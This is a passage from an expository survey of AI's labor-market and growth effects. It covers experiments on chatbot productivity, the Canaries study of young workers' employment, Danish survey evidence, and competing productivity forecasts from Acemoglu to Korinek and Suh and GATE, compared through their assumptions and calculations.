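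The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with it took 11 minutes less, or 40 percent less time, and the quality of its work was 18 percent higher. Weaker writers gained most, since people with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points and also saved time, while those with high grades only saved time. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

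The gap between weak and strong writers narrowed largely because ChatGPT was writing for both. A third of the participants with access handed in its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less doing so. Noy and Zhang found that the people who used ChatGPT got no better grades than its raw output did. They thought it unclear whether this pointed to ChatGPT replacing workers or helping them. They expected smaller gains in real jobs, because their tasks required no knowledge of a particular company and nobody had to check facts.

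Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a real workplace before ChatGPT was released. A large American software company had given its customer support agents an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

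People often describe this study as a randomized trial, but apart from a pilot with about 50 workers it was not one. Managers chose who got the tool and when, and training sessions were scarce, so agents on the same team started at different times. The three economists used those differences in timing to estimate

chats resolved per hour = month effect + agent effect + experience effect + β × (1 if the agent has the tool, 0 if not).

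The month effect controls for busy seasons. The agent effect controls for lasting differences between people, which matters because the agents who got the tool were already better than those who never did. Comparing agents only within the same months and locations gives a gain of 24 percent, while the full equation gives 15 percent. The sample covered 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines.

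In "Generative AI at Work", a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support agents given an AI assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more chats per hour. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had learned something. The first version of the study, released in April 2023, put the gains at 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, and the results changed little before publication in 2025.

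Economists were used to computers favoring skilled workers, so they were surprised by a technology that helped novices most. Some took it as a hopeful sign for equality. But neither experiment measured wages or hiring. A company whose novices perform like veterans has less reason to pay for veterans, and it may also need fewer novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that the AI tool disrupted the workflows of top agents.

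### Power and Progress

In May 2023, while other economists were measuring the effects of chatbots, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT published *Power and Progress*, a book about who decides what such machines are for. It attacks the belief that higher productivity raises wages, which they call the "productivity bandwagon."

Their argument depends on the difference between average productivity and marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Suppose four cashiers serve 400 customers a day, and a shop replaces them with four checkout machines and one attendant. Output per worker rises from 100 customers to 400. But a second attendant would add almost nothing, so the shop has no reason to hire one or to bid up the wage. Employers hire according to what the next worker would add, and many kinds of automation raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity.

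Acemoglu and Johnson supported this with a thousand years of history. Better mills and plows raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. British wages barely rose for decades after the first textile factories opened, and power looms ruined the hand weavers. Workers did better later, when new industries had created new tasks for them and they had formed unions and won the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that technology helps workers if it makes them more useful and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains, and that both conditions depend on choices. They thought the AI industry was choosing badly by trying to build machines that imitate people instead of tools that give nurses, teachers and electricians better information. They recommended stronger unions, public funding for tools that assist workers, and the breakup of the largest technology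 companies. They also wanted to close the gap between taxes on labor, which take more than 25 percent of what a firm spends on it, and taxes on equipment and software, which take about 5 percent.

The most damaging objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which tools will help workers. The customer support assistant fit the book's recommendations, since it left people in charge and helped the weakest workers most. But Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warned that firms might respond either by hiring more novices or by building systems to replace them. Employment of young people later fell in customer service and some other occupations. Bank teller jobs, by contrast, grew after cash machines arrived, even though the machines had seemed likely to replace tellers. The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which engineers and regulators can't tell from a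 tool's design.

The objection does little to weaken the proposal to tax labor and software equally, which would not require anyone to pick winners. It is a stronger argument against funding helpful tools. Steering also becomes harder as machines improve, because fewer tasks remain in which a person adds anything. Support for steering has grown nonetheless. The July 2026 statement *We Must Act Now* called for steering AI to complement people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reported that Acemoglu signed it and that Brynjolfsson, who had been puzzled by Acemoglu's low productivity forecasts, helped organize it.

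### Canaries

For nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, economists found little effect on employment. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported one among young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In a later version, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after accounting for other changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

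*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to language models, using the β score from *GPTs are GPTs*. The August 2026 revision reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The first version of the study reported a gap of 13 percent and the second 16 percent, but both used a different calculation. Under the new calculation, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

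Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 percent over the same period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of their losses in more exposed jobs. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because they let them go any faster. Base pay hardly changed.

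Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in how common it was. Working with Claude had no such effect on young people, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. One possible reason is that language models can reproduce what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, but less of what people learn on the job.

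### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Critics immediately proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, remote work, or noise left over from the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so timing alone can't separate the effects of higher rates from those of language models.

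The 2026 revision tests these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for each:

| Adjustment | Employment change for ages 22–25, most exposed fifth against least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9% |
| All three | −8%, not statistically significant |

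Interest rates don't explain the gap on this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. Overhiring in technology is also a weak explanation, since the result barely changes when computer occupations are excluded and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are.

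Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so exposure and education largely overlap. If AI replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to find. But the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect if something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. The data aren't enough to tell which is right.

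Part of the decline also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, and young people's employment in them had been falling relative to other jobs since the middle of 2020. The relative decline since that peak is about 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom, and the other 17 have come since ChatGPT appeared.

The most serious doubt is whether the ADP payroll sample represents the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data, but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is not distinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and more of their employees are in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*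 that the estimates comparing workers within the same firm, which made the headlines in 2025, have also become more sensitive to technical choices. They present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites American and British studies that also found weaker hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI from 2022. Young people's prospects in these jobs have probably worsened, and AI plausibly caused part of this, but nobody has established how much.

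### Why exposure measures disagree

All of this depends on knowing which jobs are exposed. In July 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they often gave different answers. According to Lichtenberg, they answer different questions:

| What the measure records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| What people do with Claude | Everyone who uses another product or none |
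| What people do with Microsoft's Copilot | The same |
| Experts' opinions of which skills AI could replace | Whether anyone uses it that way, and at what cost |
| ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task | The same |
| Mentions of AI skills in job advertisements | Uses that employers don't advertise |

Measures of what AI could do give consistently higher figures than records of its use. The gap partly reflects slow adoption, so a job that looks safe in usage data may only be one where firms haven't started using AI. The measures disagreed most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the occupations people most often call endangered. The term "highly exposed" therefore means little without the name of the measure used.

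The disagreement between exposure measures matters less when comparing large groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and with each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Errors about particular occupations partly cancel when each fifth contains more than a hundred of them. These errors matter far more to a worker choosing a career or a government deciding whom to retrain. Economists also use exposure shares to forecast growth, and the choice of measure can multiply the result.

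### The Danish evidence

Economists can ask workers whether they use AI instead of guessing. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, and most employers encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

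*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. Its current abstract rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years and extends the finding to heavy users and early-career jobs. Some people who adopted chatbots changed occupation, and the mix of tasks shifted, but neither changed total hours or earnings. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), again reported wide adoption, new AI-related tasks and no measurable change in pay.

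That result seems to contradict the American one, and some of the difference may come from design. The Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters. If every firm in an occupation hires fewer graduates because managers expect AI to improve, both groups shrink together and the comparison detects no effect. The firms that adopt first may also be the healthiest, which could hide any harm from adoption. But this design also removes much of what could bias the American study, because a rise in interest rates affects adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation alike. The difference in timing matters too, since the Danish evidence ends in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American gap has kept growing since then.

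Unemployment among recent American graduates has not jumped either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but that broader rate had not risen significantly either. This is compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to that gap but not to unemployment.

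The latest national figures show weak hiring more than mass layoffs. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in December. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a December report in Fortune. That is a little over 0.1 percent of American jobs. The count could be too high, since executives may blame AI for their own mistakes, or too low, since a firm that simply stops hiring announces no layoffs.

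### What changed by April 2026

Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from early April, reported that most economists still saw little sign that AI had disrupted the job market. But they had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon would. Daniel Rock, who helped write *GPTs are GPTs*, said, "I don't think AI has hit the labor market yet," but added that he thought it was coming.

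They changed their minds after seeing what the machines could do, not because of the labor data, which had hardly changed. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago had been skeptical of ChatGPT in 2022 because it made too many mistakes for professional work. In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and Imas began to think of AI as an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. For others the change came in the months before the article, with Claude Code, which writes software on request, and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution realized that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates.

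The early studies looked at tools that helped people work, so they missed the effects of agents that could do the work themselves. Both experiments tested chatbots that helped a person through a short task. The ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* were based on the models of early 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues warned that new abilities would change them. An agent that finishes a whole assignment does more than speed up the assistant who used to do it. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that by March 2026, GPT-5.4 was competing with professionals on assignments that took them seven hours on average. Expert judges preferred its work or called it a tie 83 percent of the time. The tasks Noy and Zhang had tested three years earlier took under half an hour.

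Skeptics had good reason to be patient, because firms adopt technology slowly. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have stopped, and thought the debate focused too much on what the technology can do. But slow adoption affects when the effects arrive, whereas many economists had treated a quiet labor market as evidence of how large they would be.

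A survey from the same weeks shows how far opinion had moved. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public what they expected. The typical economist expected AI to improve substantially by 2030 and the share of adults in the labor force to fall only as much as aging would explain. For a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the economists' median forecast was that 55 percent of adults would be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, as InvestmentNews reported in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. With slow progress, they expected 59.2 percent. Experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

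Even the new concern was mostly about a painful transition, after which people would find other work. Anton Korinek was one of the few who asked what happens if AI becomes better than people at every task. He told the Times that unemployment insurance and retraining are meant to help workers through temporary shocks, but "this one might actually be a more permanent shock."

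## Why do ten-year growth forecasts range from almost nothing to 30% a year?

In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. A year later, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* put the gain at less than a tenth of a point a year. In 2025, a group of AI researchers published GATE, a model in which the world economy's growth reaches 30 percent a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's gain would raise productivity by less than 1 percent, while 30 percent annual growth would make the economy almost fourteen times as large.

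Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lined up 14 such estimates. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek wrote one of them for the Brookings Institution, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel wrote another that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published. Others came from the OECD and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Apart from GATE, the highest growth rate belongs to Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Eight of the estimates cover the whole range:

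| Source | Measure | Effect of AI | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labor productivity | +1.5 points a year for ten years | Forecast, starting once most firms use AI |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | Productivity and output | +18% over ten years, and 1 point a year from faster innovation | Scenario |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP | +0.66% or +0.71% in total over ten years | Forecast, as an upper limit |
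| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Productivity; TFP | +0.8 to 1.3 points a year; +0.68 points a year | Forecasts by two methods |
| OECD, 2024 | US TFP | +0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Forecast, as a range of scenarios |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US productivity and GDP | +1.5% in total by 2035 | Forecast |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP | Growth of about 18% a year | Scenario |
| GATE, 2025 | World GDP | Growth of 30% a year by 2035 | Simulation |

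People who compare these figures often mix up the units. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calls the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek "25-fold" by dividing Korinek's 18 percent by Acemoglu's 0.71 percent. But the 18 percent is GDP growth in a single year, while the 0.71 percent is a TFP gain over ten years. Converting both to yearly rates makes the gap about 250-fold.

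Forecasts in the middle of the range are closer together than they look, because some are for labor productivity and others for total factor productivity (TFP). When TFP rises, firms buy more equipment, so labor productivity rises further. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to estimate labor productivity gains. By that ratio, Goldman's 1.5 points of labor productivity equal about 1 point of TFP, not far above the OECD's highest figure.

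### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu gets his result by multiplying four numbers, which he can do because of Hulten's theorem, proved by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978. When an activity gets cheaper, TFP rises by the proportional saving times spending on the activity as a share of GDP. If firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping and new software cuts the cost by a tenth, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The gain doesn't depend on how much other work relies on bookkeeping, or on how much more bookkeeping firms buy at the new price. This is because firms in a competitive economy have already divided their money among activities so that the last dollar earns the same return in every activity, and shifting a little money between them gains almost nothing.

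That reasoning holds only for small changes. Suppose half of all tasks became 90 percent cheaper. The same spending would then buy 2.3 times as much if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, 3.2 times as much if it were one, and 5.5 times as much if it were two. Hulten's theorem doesn't include the elasticity, so it gives the same answer in all three cases. Acemoglu's changes are so small that, with his inputs, raising the elasticity from one half to two changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

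His inputs are these:

- About 20 percent of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI. The figure comes from the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*.
- Firms can profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had reached this share in a study of computer vision.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of a task. This is the average of the 40 percent time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14 percent gain in the first version of the customer support study.
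- Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, and the rest, such as offices and equipment, costs as much as before.

Multiplying the first two numbers (0.20 × 0.23) gives the share of tasks AI affects, 4.6 percent. Multiplying the other two (0.27 × 0.57) gives the saving on each of those tasks, 15.4 percent. The product of these two results is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.71 percent over ten years.

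That figure comes from the April 2024 draft, and people still quote it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives 0.66 percent, as does the NBER version. The first three inputs stayed the same, so the new total implies that the labor share used in the calculation fell to just over 53 percent. Acemoglu then cut the estimate again, to less than 0.53 percent, because the experiments behind the 27 percent had tested easy tasks, in which anyone can check the result and the steps that lead to it are simple. He expected AI to save less on hard tasks such as diagnosing a persistent cough, which meets neither condition.

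### The same formula with other inputs

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek had done the same kind of multiplication a year before Acemoglu. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain in overall productivity. The two calculations assume similar gains on a task once somebody uses AI, 27 percent in Acemoglu's and 30 percent in theirs. The OECD also assumed 30 percent. The calculations differ in how much of the economy AI reaches. In Acemoglu's, it affects labor costs worth about 2.5 percent of GDP, while in theirs it affects 60 percent of the economy.

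Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and put in their own reading of the evidence for each input. Their median estimate was 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, or roughly ten times Acemoglu's. It takes surprisingly little to get close to that. The inputs below are illustrations, not the ones Aghion and Bunel chose, and the labor share stays at 53.5 percent throughout:

| Change | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Labor cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
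|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 47% | 23% | 27% | 1.6% |
| More tasks profitable | 20% | 60% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | 47% | 60% | 40% | 6.0% |

The 47 percent is the lower estimate in *GPTs are GPTs* for a language model with software built around it, and the 40 percent is Noy and Zhang's result alone. No single change raises the gain above 2 percent, but the changes multiply. The 23 percent is probably the weakest input because it applies to systems that inspect images. These often need cameras and a costly custom model for each use, whereas a firm can start using a chatbot by paying a subscription.

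Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of using a task-based method. If AI does for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. If it does what computers did for the United States around 2000, it adds 0.8. Both figures depend on a guess about which earlier technology AI resembles.

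Researchers at Anthropic estimated higher growth from models that already existed. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, their November 2025 estimate was 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year and 1.8 points of labor productivity growth. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in the result, and compares the TFP estimate with the Congressional Budget Office's assumption of 0.1 points a year.

This formula can't produce growth of 18 or 30 percent a year, even with the most generous inputs. If every task were exposed to AI and profitable to automate, and machines saved the whole cost of labor, costs would fall by 53.5 percent and output would slightly more than double. That is growth of about 8 percent a year for ten years, after which the gain is used up. The formula measures the effect of a single improvement. It leaves out what happens when machines that can do everything also build more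 machines and do research.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity but bases his estimate on only two, automating tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. He leaves out better machines for work already automated, and new tasks. Tractors and computers kept improving for decades after they first replaced workers, so leaving out these improvements probably biases a long forecast downward. The bias is smaller over ten years.

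### Tasks in order of computing power

Korinek and Suh model the limits of automation differently. They break work into tasks far smaller than those in O\*NET and rank them by the computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding up a spreadsheet column needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, though people find it effortless. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially, as computing power does. The computation used to train the leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months.

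People will always have work if tasks get harder without limit, because there will always be some tasks machines can't yet do. But if the hardest human task needs a finite amount of computation, machines will eventually be able to do every task. Korinek and Suh's argument for a limit is that the human brain computes at a finite rate.

Their model combines tasks with an elasticity below one, so each task holds back the others, and it treats a person and a machine as equally good at any task below the threshold. An example with invented numbers has one unit of labor, three units of machines, equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half:

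| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

Automation raises wages at first. When machines can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and the wage more than doubles because their labor is scarce. Beyond that point, the wage falls as people crowd into fewer tasks. At 75 percent automation, machines make up three of the four units of input and can do three quarters of the tasks, so machines and labor are equally scarce. The wage has then fallen by more than half from its peak, though a quarter of the tasks still need people. If machines can do more than that, there aren't enough of them to do every task they could, so some people work on automated tasks beside them and nobody earns more than it costs to rent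 a machine.

Saving can reverse this for a time. If the economy builds 19 units of machines for each unit of labor, the tipping point moves from 75 to 95 percent, and workers become scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates cognitive jobs and wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. But if automation reaches every task, saving can't restore wages.

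Growth takes off for the same reason that wages fall. As long as people are scarce, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Once machines can stand in for people, output is proportional to machines plus people, and each additional machine adds as much as the first. If a machine produces half its own cost in a year and its owners reinvest half of that, the stock of machines grows by 25 percent a year, before wear and tear, and output eventually grows as fast.

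Korinek and Suh took their dates from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that general intelligence was 5 to 20 years away. In Cunningham's summary of their simulations, full automation in 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18 percent a year, and wages fall by around 85 percent. With full automation in five years, growth reaches about the same rate much sooner, and output doubles every four years. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, where tasks have no upper limit, output and wages both rise at the pace of the past century.

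Korinek and Suh's 18 percent therefore follows from a date they took from a computer scientist, and they gave no probability for that date. They also assumed that computing power is the obstacle to automation, but a firm might have other reasons for keeping people, such as the cost of reorganizing or customers who want a human judge or priest.

GATE also starts from computing power, but it calculates how much the economy would buy. One part of the model converts computation into AI ability, a second converts ability into automated tasks, and a third lets research raise productivity. The model assumes that a planner chooses investment to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. Epoch AI, the institute that built GATE, reports in *AI and explosive growth redux* that under the default settings growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.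 Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

A simple calculation helps explain the first of those results. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between tasks. With that elasticity, if AI does 30 percent of equally important tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the rest, output can rise to at most about two and a half times its original level. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in about five years, then stop unless AI took over more tasks.

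The planner is the least realistic part of GATE, Epoch AI's model. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion. By comparison, Americans were spending roughly $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment in late 2026, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Unlike the planner, real investors don't know that the model is true, and they can't collect most of the benefit if it is. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next decade, although some reasonable settings produce that result. Epoch AI offered the model for qualitative insight.

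### Do the two camps disagree about economics?

Cunningham concluded that optimists and pessimists disagree more about how much AI will improve than about economics, and that many economists in effect assumed no improvement. Most of the forecasts fit this explanation. Acemoglu based his exposure figure on what raters in early 2023 thought a language model could do, and held it constant until 2034. Goldman's analysts assumed that AI could handle tasks up to a fixed difficulty of four on a seven-point scale. IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe shortened the forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture transformation over a longer period. Penn Wharton did assume some progress, with savings per task rising from 25 to 40 percent, but over decades.

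The two sides also use closely related economics. Korinek and Suh wrote that they were working in the spirit of Acemoglu and Restrepo, and took from them the idea of a threshold that divides tasks between people and machines.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, came close to a direct test. Their paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September, puts three sets of assumptions about AI into one model, with an elasticity of one half between tasks in all of them:

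| Scenario | GDP in 2030, against no AI | Forecasts it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | Acemoglu, the OECD |
| Substantial | +8.3% | Goldman Sachs; Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; Aghion and Bunel |
| Extreme | +32% | Korinek and Suh, GATE |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. The same equations therefore reproduce most of the published range, which is good evidence for Cunningham's explanation. But the three scenarios also differ in how widely firms use AI and how often they use it to replace people. Economists who agree about what the next AI model will be able to do can still disagree about how firms will use it. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between Goldman and the OECD to this kind of disagreement. Both thought AI was useful, but they differed over whether regulation, liability and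 old habits would keep firms from using it.

Cunningham's account explains the models of 2023 to 2025 better than it explains what economists believed in 2026, as measured by opinion surveys. Karger and colleagues found that the median economist expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and still forecast annual growth of 2.5 percent, as did the median AI company employee. Official and private forecasters had typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14 percent chance and thought it could raise growth a great deal, but they expected the advances they thought more likely to leave GDP and TFP close to their historical trends.

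### Acemoglu's defense

Acemoglu argued that, so long as AI works by lowering the cost of particular tasks, its effect on TFP follows from how many tasks it reaches and how much it saves on each. He defended this method on the grounds that anyone who forecasts a larger effect has to say which input is wrong. That is a fair demand, and Aghion and Bunel met it. Acemoglu found his own estimate disappointing beside the industry's promises, but said, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

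Acemoglu had been even more skeptical in 2023, when the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, which had polled economists about robots in 2014 under an earlier name, asked its panel about AI. It asked whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades, and whether the effect would be much bigger than the internet's. Acemoglu commented that there was no evidence firms could use language models effectively in production. The customer support study, which came out that year, provided such evidence, and he used it in his own calculation a year later.

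Some other members of the panel worried more about timing than size. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected "a very substantial increase in growth rates" eventually, perhaps after more than ten years. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley thought 2033 to 2053 was about right, given how long earlier technologies took. Richard Thaler of Chicago doubted the idea because the internet and the smartphone had not "moved the needle." Caroline Hoxby of Stanford was confident that the answer was uncertain and had seen no analysis that convinced her.

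Acemoglu's method works best over two or three years, when the list of tasks AI can do changes slowly compared with firms' habits. Over ten years, the first two inputs have to be forecast, but he used measurements. Neither of the experiments behind his 27 percent figure tested anything like the seven-hour assignments on which models were competing with professionals by March 2026.

### Late 2026

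American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and that labor costs per unit of output fell. Manufacturing productivity grew by 0.3 percent.

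The Brookings economists assumed that productivity would grow 1.5 percent a year without AI. Adding Goldman's effect raises that to about 3 percent, and adding Acemoglu's, with the extra investment, raises it to 1.6. Growth over the past year was between the two. One year is weak evidence for either estimate, because productivity growth often swings by a point or more for reasons unrelated to technology, and Goldman's ten-year period starts only once most firms have adopted AI.

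*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson took the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase", the upward part of the J-curve. Two studies from the Federal Reserve system give reasons for doubt. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, confirmed that productivity had climbed well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022 and that industries using more AI had grown faster. But they found that a few industries produced most of the gain and that AI adoption explained little of the overall change. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, dated most of the pickup to before generative AI had spread and reported that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They still thought AI would probably have large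 and lasting effects on productivity.

The forecasts in Cunningham's table are about supply, meaning how much an economy can produce with the same people. The data center boom is easier to see, but it raises demand, because construction means spending money now, whether or not the machines ever make anyone more productive. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the size of this demand effect by running the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without the boom.

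By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 point of that went to imports, mostly computers, which don't count toward American GDP, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. Other private investment fell from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP, and the higher interest rates that follow extra demand discourage home building. Furman calculated that if both the boom and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a point lower the next year, well short of a recession. He stressed that this estimate came from a single model.

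On the supply side, Furman believed that AI was beginning to raise productivity a little, and called the signs "debatable and not large." All but the most explosive forecasts are consistent with that. Even those may not be contradicted yet, because in the model that Korinek and colleagues built, nearly all of the difference between the modest and the extreme scenario comes after 2027.

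## How did general intelligence enter the mainstream research program?

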